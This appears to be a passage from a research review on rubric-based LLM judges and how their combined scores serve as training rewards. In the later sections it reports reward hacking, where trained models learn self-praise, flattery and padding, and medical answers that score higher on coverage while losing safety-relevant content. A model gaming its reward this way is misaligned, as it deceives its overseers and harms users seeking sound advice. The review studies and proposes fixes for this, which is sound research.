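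The HealthBench rubrics may have revealed even more about the right answer. The natural reference there is the clinician-approved answer, which is also the one the judge should prefer, so if the rubrics were based on it, they described the winner in advance. Rubrics written without a reference also beat plain scoring, though by less, and this is better evidence that the criteria themselves help. Even this gain may partly reflect fewer ties, because a judge earned credit only if it scored the better answer higher, and giving both answers an 8 counted as wrong.

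The training results let us separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different kinds of reward, then tested it on 1,000 other prompts. The judge saw the reference directly in the first row below, while in the second row only the model that wrote the rubric saw it.

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
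|---|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One overall score, prompt-specific rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one, so a reference answer provides about half of the rubric's benefit. Rubrics written by physicians reached 34.8%, about the same as the generated ones.

HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, which gives an advantage to a model trained on rubric scores. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science questions, avoids this problem. After training on about 20,000 science prompts, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than models trained with plain scoring. On HealthBench, after training on medical prompts, the relative gain was up to 31%.

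A rubric also helps when small judges are used in training, but the gain does not shrink steadily as judges get larger. With Qwen 7B as the judge, the rubric raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with Qwen 14B, 0.8 with Qwen 32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

A fixed list of criteria did worse than the tailored rubrics. The list covered factual correctness, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness, and a formula weighted the four equally. It is much closer than a tailored rubric to the usual "helpful and accurate" prompt. Gunjal and colleagues think it did worse because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires.

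Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, ahead of a weighted sum of separate yes/no scores. The sum used hand-picked weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The importance labels may not have mattered much, since the trained model's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8% when they removed the labels from the rubrics.

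### Accuracy and safety on RewardBench 2

A rubric can make a judge less accurate when a model writes it from the question alone. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five of the six RewardBench 2 domains, leaving out Ties. The judge picked the best of the candidate answers, either with no rubric or with one that a model had written for that question. Rubric-ARM-8B, in the second row, includes a model trained to write rubrics.

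| Judge | Rubric writer | Factuality | Focus | Math | Precise instructions | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.2 | 74.4 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 47.7 | 77.7 | 51.8 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5 | 77.4 | 62.7 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 69.1 | 88.6 | 70.7 | 45.0 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
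| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.7 |

Rubrics can make a judge less accurate on factuality and safety even when its average score barely changes. With rubrics it wrote itself, DeepSeek gained about 12 points on precise instruction following but lost 4 on factuality and 7 on safety, leaving its average almost unchanged. In all six pairings of a general-purpose judge and a rubric writer for which Yue and colleagues report results by domain, scores rose on precise instruction following and fell on factuality and safety.

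The likely reason is that the rubric writer never sees the answers. If a question says to avoid a certain letter, the writer can include that rule in the rubric so that the judge remembers to check it. But the writer can't tell from a question which fact a wrong answer will get wrong, and so can only list accuracy as a general criterion, along with other items that may distract the judge. For a dangerous request, the writer might list what a full answer would contain, which would reward compliance. Yue and colleagues did not test this explanation.

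The researchers examined 200 wrong verdicts from each domain, all of which Qwen3-8B had reached using rubrics it wrote itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified the causes. The most common was a missing criterion, at 34%, followed by misaligned or overly rigid criteria, at 24%. Telling the judge to treat the rubric only as an AI-generated reference did not solve the problem.

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written without a reference still helped. The two results may differ because the questions and the flaws in the answers were different. A rubric for a medical question can easily mention warnings and specific doses, which o3 removed from many of the worse answers. A wrong answer on RewardBench 2 may cover everything the rubric asks for but contain one false statement.

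General guidance for a whole domain worked much better than a new rubric for each question. Yue and colleagues' method, Eval-Skill, gives the judge a procedure to follow and principles for particular situations. With this guidance, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 57.0 to 70.5, its factuality score from 52.2 to 64.3, and its safety score from 69.6 to 93.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached an average of 86.8.

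However, Eval-Skill built each set of instructions from 100 labelled cases in the same benchmark domain. The plain judge had no such examples, so the gain comes from both clearer instructions and information about how the benchmark is labelled. JudgeProfile's gain from new weights also depended on labels. The large improvement in safety probably comes partly from learning when a refusal is the correct answer in this benchmark.

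Judges can also do better on precise instructions by checking them with code. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ARJudge, a trained judge that writes criteria for each prompt and combines written analysis with code, which can check things like length and structure. It outperformed earlier fine-tuned judges, but its training data, criteria and use of code all differ from theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more criteria.

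### What happens when little else changes?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, came closer to changing only the criteria. Five judges from three companies scored news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chatbot replies from USR. In one condition, the judges received the original guidelines for human annotators, and in another, the same guidelines split into a list of sub-criteria. In both, they gave one score for each quality, which Han and Kim compared with the same human labels.

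Splitting qualities into smaller parts did not improve the judges' agreement with human labels. On SummEval, their combined agreement with experts fell from a tau of 0.501 to 0.480 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.047 to +0.003). On the other two datasets, agreement was unchanged to three decimal places. HealthBench is a weak test of splitting because its human labels already covered one criterion at a time. The experiment also split narrow qualities such as coherence, rather than splitting overall quality into helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

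Han and Kim then tried to make the criteria clearer. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of the list for each quality, with a maximum of five. They gave it the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other sub-criteria in the same way.

| | SummEval (tau) | HealthBench (macro-F1) | USR (rank correlation) |
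|---|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | 0.501 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Split into sub-criteria | 0.480 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Split, disputed items rewritten | 0.494 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Split, other items rewritten | 0.516 | 0.665 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed items raised agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits left it at 0.572. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. In all three datasets, agreement with humans was slightly higher after the control edits than after the rewrites, although the confidence intervals for these differences included zero.

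An unclear criterion can have two reasonable readings. For example, "relevance" could mean that a summary contains only important points or that it contains every important point. If an editor chooses one reading, the judges will agree more, but the editor can't know which reading the annotators used without human labels or further instructions. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what each criterion should mean.

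A criterion can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict even when the judge interprets the answer correctly. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. It wrote that the answer failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* provides another comparison in which little changes except the number of criteria. A judge graded search results on exactness (how precisely a passage answers the query), topicality, coverage and contextual fit, using a separate prompt for each. A further prompt combined the four grades into one label. The study also tested each criterion alone, with the same model and grading prompt. The figures below are tau values between the judge's ranking of search systems and the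 ranking based on human labels, for test collections from three years of the TREC search competition. The first four columns are for Llama 3 8B, and the averages are calculated from the published results.

| Criteria | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | Average | Average with Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| Exactness only | 0.891 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.919 |
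| Topicality only | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Coverage only | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| Contextual fit only | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.910 |

Exactness alone did slightly better than all four criteria together. It fell clearly behind the best version in only one of 12 comparisons, while the four-criteria version did so in two, and its average was slightly higher with both models. The paper still concludes that using all four is the most reliable choice, because that version fell clearly behind so rarely. Using several criteria does give some protection against a bad choice, since someone picking one in advance might have picked topicality, which did worse. But the results are no general reason to expect four criteria to beat one good one.

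Results against ordinary single-prompt judges are also mixed. With Llama 3 8B on the 2023 collection, the four-criterion method had a tau of 0.952, compared with 0.892 to 0.931 for three established single-prompt methods. On the 2019 collection, all three single-prompt methods did slightly better. High tau values are a poor guide to the accuracy of individual labels. On the 2023 data, only 39% of the judge's labels matched the human label exactly on the four-point scale, and another 38% were one point off. The four-criterion method also took more than five times as long as one of the single-prompt methods with the same model.

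More criteria did help in one of Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments. A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench, compared with 34.9% for one trained with only the essential items of each rubric. A model that had seen a reference answer wrote the additional items specifically for each prompt, so they probably added useful information as well as length.

### When the labels change with the rubric

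The largest reported gain in agreement comes from *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a project on models that write code for charts, web pages and other visual output. Three AI judges and 20 people rated 100 examples, both with an overall score and with a rubric. Each rubric combined general checks for the type of task with requirements taken from the example's instruction.

| Judge | Alpha, direct score | Alpha, rubric | Tau, direct score | Tau, rubric |
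|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

However, the people used the same rubric as the judges. The direct columns compare a judge's overall impression with a person's, while the rubric columns compare two completed checklists. A judge and a person are likely to agree on whether a page has three purple buttons, even if they disagree about how good the page is. Sun and colleagues do not report how the judges' rubric scores compare with the people's direct ratings, which would show whether the rubric made the judges better at predicting human opinions.

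One of their examples shows how a rubric could still improve a judgment. A model reproduced a web page but placed the footer over the last section, hiding part of a button. The judge that gave an overall score identified the mistake but still gave the page 78 out of 100, higher than about four fifths of the examples. The visual rubric had five items with weights between 0.8 and 1.0. The page met only one, which had a weight of 0.8 out of a total of 4.4, so it scored 0.18. But three of the four failures involved the misplaced footer, so the rubric counted much of the same mistake three times.

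The training results are evidence that doesn't depend on how people filled in a checklist. Sun and colleagues selected two training sets of equal size from the same pool, one by rubric score and one by overall score. The model trained on the rubric-selected examples did better on every benchmark, with gains ranging from less than a point on one web design test to 24 points on one chart format. In a smaller experiment on Python charts, a model trained with the rubric as its reward scored 6.9 points higher than one trained with a direct score.

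Even so, they still used an overall score for tasks such as reproducing a web page from an image, because the rubrics missed some differences that were visible only when the two pages were side by side. The overall score has 30% to 40% of the weight in the training reward for those tasks.

A similar change of labels complicates the results on student essays. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human raters on three sets of essays. It also used an instruction-following test in which experts gave each answer an overall score and answered yes/no questions about individual requirements. The ranges for essays cover the four or five criteria in each rubric.

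| Material | Judge | Tau, overall score | Tau, criteria in one call | Tau, criteria in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.39–0.46 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Essay set 1 | Llama | 0.58 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Essay set 4 | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Essay set 4 | Llama | 0.70 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Essay set 6 | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.52–0.61 |
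| Essay set 6 | Llama | 0.67 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Instruction following | Llama | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Criterion scores were usually no closer to the human scores than overall scores were, and often further away. But the table compares the judge's overall scores with people's overall scores, and its scores for each criterion, such as organisation, with people's scores for that criterion. Some criteria may be harder to rate. The table therefore doesn't show whether combining the judge's criterion scores would have predicted the human overall grade better than the judge's own overall score did.

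Huynh and colleagues suggest that separate criteria help when the overall rubric is complicated, as it is for essay set 1. GPT-4o's results on that set fit this explanation. When it scored five criteria in one call, four of those scores had a higher tau than its overall score. But Llama's results on the same essays don't fit, because its overall score agreed with people more than any of its criterion scores did.

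Examples and context had a clearer effect on GPT-4o. When Huynh and colleagues added three scored essays and background to the criterion prompts and kept the calls separate, its range on essay set 1 rose to between 0.47 and 0.55. On instruction following, the number of calls mattered most. When GPT-4o answered all the yes/no questions in one call, it leaned heavily towards "yes", as one might expect from a halo effect, and its tau fell to 0.17.

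To compare overall essay scores with criterion scores from the same kind of rater, Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance and treated pairs with conflicting criteria as ties. Their version of tau takes ties into account:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / √(pairs decided by ranking 1 × pairs decided by ranking 2)

Suppose the overall scores decide all of 100 pairs, Pareto dominance decides 70, and the two agree on all 70. Tau is then 70 / √(100 × 70), or 0.84, which is below 1 only because Pareto dominance leaves 30 pairs tied. For human raters, tau between overall scores and Pareto verdicts was 0.59 to 0.68 on the three essay sets. Ties are not the only cause of these lower values, because different people gave the two kinds of score, using criteria that only partly matched. Huynh and colleagues attribute some of the lower agreement to conservative aggregation, but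 their main results use only Pareto dominance for the essays, so they don't show how much it lowers agreement.

### Finding mistakes and finding omissions

Breaking a judgment into parts can also make a judge focus on the wrong things. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. Each judge did the task in a single call, using one of several prompts.

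One prompt asked the judge to list the claims in the candidate answer and check each against the reference. Another asked it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered them. The third, holistic prompt told the judge to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style bias, without listing claims. The holistic judge therefore also combined several criteria, though implicitly, so the experiment compares ways of dividing up an answer more than it compares many criteria with one.

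The ranges below cover four judge models, except that only three of them used the prompt that lists the reference's claims.

| Test set | How the flawed answers fail | Holistic prompt | Lists the candidate's claims | Lists the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | State a falsehood, often a common misconception | 93–97% | 96–98% | 96–99% |
| ASQA | Omit half of the reference's answers | 70–85% | 55–78% | 87–98% |
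| QAMPARI | Omit half of a list | 99–100% | 93–98% | 99–100% |

On ASQA, judges scored 7 to 15.5 points higher with the holistic prompt than when they listed the candidate's claims. On TruthfulQA, listing those claims matched or beat the holistic prompt, and its lead was statistically significant for two of the four judges. Checking each claim in an answer is a good way to find false claims, but it doesn't reveal missing ones because they are never on the list. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it listed the candidate's claims, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

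The holistic prompt mentions completeness and the main claim-listing prompt does not, which could have explained the gap, so Zhang tested a version that told the judge to consider completeness while listing the candidate's claims. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this version, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens on ASQA than the holistic prompt did.

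The flawed answers were artificial, and the fully supported ones were exact copies of the reference. Which prompt does best also depends on whether an omission counts as a failure. One ASQA answer gives the date when the US states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covers its passage. The constructed label is "partly supported", but Zhang, who labelled 60 examples by hand, marked it as supported. Against the hand labels, the ranking of the prompts reversed for all three judges that used every prompt. Listing the candidate's claims gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, the holistic prompt gave 52 or 53, and listing the reference's claims gave 50 to 52. These differences are small, and the labels come from one person.

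The serious failures in an answer are often omissions. A medical answer can contain only true statements and still leave out the warning to call an ambulance. A judge that scores accuracy by checking each claim will give that answer full marks for accuracy. To catch the omission, the judge needs another criterion that specifies the warning, or a reference answer that includes it.

### Which judges gain the most?

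Weaker judges seem to depend more on the rubric, which can help or hurt them. The rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from preferences helped Qwen3-8B far more than Claude Sonnet 4, probably because a stronger judge considers many of the same things without a rubric. But when Yue and colleagues used rubrics that DeepSeek wrote from the question alone, safety accuracy fell by 20 points for Qwen3-4B, 16 for Qwen3-8B and 7 for DeepSeek itself. The weaker judges may have followed bad criteria that the stronger one partly ignored. On factuality, however, DeepSeek lost the most accuracy.

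The content of the criteria seems to matter more than their number. The clearest gains came from rubrics that named facts or requirements specific to the question, especially when the rubric writer had a reference answer. Splitting existing guidelines into smaller parts gave the judge no new information and did not improve its agreement with people. A generic instruction to consider accuracy is also unlikely to help a judge that lacks the right answer.

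None of these experiments compares the same judge's overall verdicts with and without separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, the most common set of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list included accuracy and helpfulness but not safety. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the closest comparison between reward models, predicting five ratings instead of helpfulness alone brought no overall gain, but safety was not one of the five.

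Such an experiment would need many cases in which the criteria conflict. Suppose 10% of 2,000 answer pairs contain a conflict, as in PRIMEAPE, and separate scores correct the verdict on one in ten of those pairs. That gives 20 more correct verdicts, a gain of one percentage point. If the new prompt also changes 280 other verdicts at random, those changes will typically shift the number of correct verdicts by about 17 (√280) in either direction, so the gain would be hard to distinguish from noise. If all 2,000 pairs contained a conflict, the same success rate would correct 200 verdicts, which would be easy to detect.

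## What happens when a model is trained on the combined score?

A judge's error can be too rare to matter on a benchmark and still ruin a training run, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards. The studies below mostly use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

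Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and wordiness among the tricks that models learn. Suppose one answer in 100 praises its own thoroughness, and the judge scores such answers too highly. On a benchmark, this error affects 1% of answers. But if training samples eight answers per question, about 8% of these groups contain a self-praising answer. That answer gets an undeserved advantage each time, so self-praise becomes more common.

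Yu and colleagues built a judge that was right on 95.0% of criteria for ordinary answers but gave false credit 18.0% of the time on answers written to fool it. Part of the judge was conventional code that checked extracted values. Without that code, false credit rose to 21.2%, but accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.3%, so a benchmark of only ordinary answers would not have shown the increase.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. At regular intervals during training, they examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose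 from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Training on even the better judge's scores produced a model that was worse in important ways. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for concision. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and only 9% was for checking whether they were true or avoided unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational and they ran each setup only once.

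*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a useful warning sign: the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores equally and doesn't change whether they rise or fall.

### Easy criteria make up for missed ones

The simplest way for a model to exploit a weighted sum is to make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the user to call an ambulance. Answer A meets that criterion and five others, for a score of 0.6. Answer B doesn't mention an ambulance but meets eight of the other nine criteria, for a score of 0.8, so training on this sum favours B.

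*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect on Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. The researchers used two HealthBench scores. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the question's own detailed rubric, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness measures how well it meets separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. The trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

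The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
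| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

If the effects are additive, removing an answer's key advice and adding one medical term raises its weighted-sum score by about six points.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. If the ambulance criterion belongs to a group of three, answer B also loses the credit for the other two.

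Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving on one criterion:

gain = the group's share of the weight × the chance that the group's other criteria all hold

Under the plain sum, meeting any one of the ten criteria adds 0.1 to the score. In a group of three, meeting a criterion adds 0.075 on average if the model meets each of the other two half the time, and 0.243 if it meets each of them 90% of the time (assuming independence). Grouping therefore reduces the reward for isolated easy points and increases the reward for completing a group.

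| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers and new weights did not. But the strict all-or-nothing rule may not be the reason for the improvement. Partial credit within groups scored 36.3, and asking the judge for one overall score did as well as the full method. The overall-score result fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation trained better models than a weighted sum.

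Every version also stayed far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and answers grew from 3,000 characters to 9,800 even with ProRubric. In a comparison across four domains, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing.

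### Criteria with a wider range of scores

Compensation is even easier when one criterion's scores vary more than the others', the problem Fan and colleagues identified. Suppose answer A meets two of three criteria and scores +3, +3 and −10, while answer B meets only the third and scores −3, −3 and +10. B wins by 4 to −4, even though the criteria have equal weights.

To cap the scores, Fan and colleagues pool all the scores in a group of answers and split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that puts scores closest to their cluster's median. The two medians become the limits. In this example, the limits are −3 and +3, and A wins by 3 to −3 after clipping.

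With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the cap raised the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 84.9% to 85.4% on one dataset and from 37.0% to 42.1% on another. Fan and colleagues used this judge to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with three runs per method. On WritingBench, which is scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3, the model trained on raw scores got 45.8, and the model trained on capped scores got 52.2.

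The study did not train on a safety criterion, and capping one could do harm. If the third criterion in the example were safety, clipping would give the unsafe answer the higher combined score. A developer who wants safety to outweigh two other criteria would need to exempt it from the cap or add a gate.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. A clear explanation of the treatment has little value after a wrong diagnosis, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. GEAR, the method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, has a language model map these dependencies for each rubric before training. It then adjusts each score:

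adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit the first criterion keeps if the second fails. By default, λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances. A criterion with several dependencies has one bracket for each.

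Suppose the explanation scores 0.9 and depends strongly on the diagnosis.

| Score for the diagnosis | Plain sum credits | Hard gate at 0.5 credits | GEAR credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

GEAR should help most in the middle row. The judge may well have given a correct diagnosis a score of only 0.4, and a hard gate would then give the explanation no credit.

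Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 across medical, writing and legal benchmarks after training with a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, training with a graph whose dependencies had been randomly rewired scored slightly lower than training with no graph (55.8 against 56.7), so the gain seems to come from having the right dependencies. People comparing 250 pairs of answers preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

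A developer can get about half of the benefit by writing the conditions into the text of each criterion and keeping the plain sum, which is simpler. When the researchers did this, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

The poor result for hard gates looks inconsistent with ProRubric's all-or-nothing groups. One likely reason is that ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on a whole group, whereas these gates multiply separate verdicts, any of which may be wrong. GEAR also discards some valid credit, keeping 65% of it on human-labelled cases, compared with 23% for hard gates. The experiment put gates on every dependency, so it is weak evidence about a single gate on safety.

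### Rescaling each criterion before adding

GRPO loses information when it adds the criterion scores before normalising them. With two answers and two yes/no criteria, if one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the better answer meets both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each criterion within the group before adding, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the advantages across all the questions in the batch to keep them stable as criteria are added.

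The order of these steps could matter a good deal for safety. Suppose a model writes eight answers, only one of them unsafe.

| Type of answer | Number | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 3 | +1.21 | +1.29 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 4 | −0.72 | −0.58 |
| Helpful and unsafe | 1 | −0.72 | −1.54 |

Adding the criteria's scores before normalising them penalises the dangerous answer no more than a useless one. Normalising each criterion's scores first penalises it much more, because an unsafe answer is unusual in this group. But if the judge was wrong to call the answer unsafe, normalising first also magnifies that mistake, as happened when Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the criteria's influence.

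GDPO doesn't help when two criteria conflict completely. Suppose two answers are helpful but unsafe and a third is safe but unhelpful. Each meets one criterion, so the totals tie. With equal weights, the normalised scores also cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues, however, describe a group with these scores as one where GDPO still finds a difference.

In experiments, GDPO raised the accuracy of a small model's calls to software tools from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. The researchers also trained models to solve maths problems within a length limit. On AIME, a hard maths competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with ordinary GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, but 92% of its answers broke the limit.

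Adjusting the weights alone was not an effective way to set priorities. Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving the problem, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Safety training may have a similar imbalance, because refusing is easier than writing a safe and useful answer, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

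Yu and colleagues combined rescaling with a gate on essential criteria. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, their method beat training on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average. The two methods differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much the rescaling contributed.

### Two judges instead of one

The choice of judge can matter even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges, each giving one overall score from the same medical rubrics. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training.

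Their method, RaRE, combines two judges and gives more weight to the more confident one. It reads the probability that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, then computes the expected rating, E, and its variance. The judge's weight is

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The first has an E of 4 and a weight of 1. The second has an E of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

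RaRE also ignores an answer if the judges' scores for it differ by more than a set amount, which was 1.2 points in the medical experiment. It does this by replacing the answer's reward with the group's average, which makes the answer's advantage 0.

| Judges | Combined by | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
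| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge until the method also ignored disagreements. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results changed erratically with the cut-off for ignoring them. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, cut-offs of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273, compared with 0.314 when the method ignored no disagreements. A real effect would probably vary more smoothly. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

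Ignoring disagreements between judges is risky for safety. If one judge flags a dangerous dose and the other misses it, the answer gets no penalty. Liu and colleagues warn about this themselves. Using the lower of the two safety scores would keep the penalty but cause more false alarms.

### Do better judgments train better models?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a judge reports its verdicts, then measured both the judge's accuracy and the quality of the models trained on its scores. They trained two small models on medical and science questions, with Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict.

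When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings. Yet training on the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. If six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. If all eight tie, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it distinguishes more answers. With the smaller judge, however, training on the ratings produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

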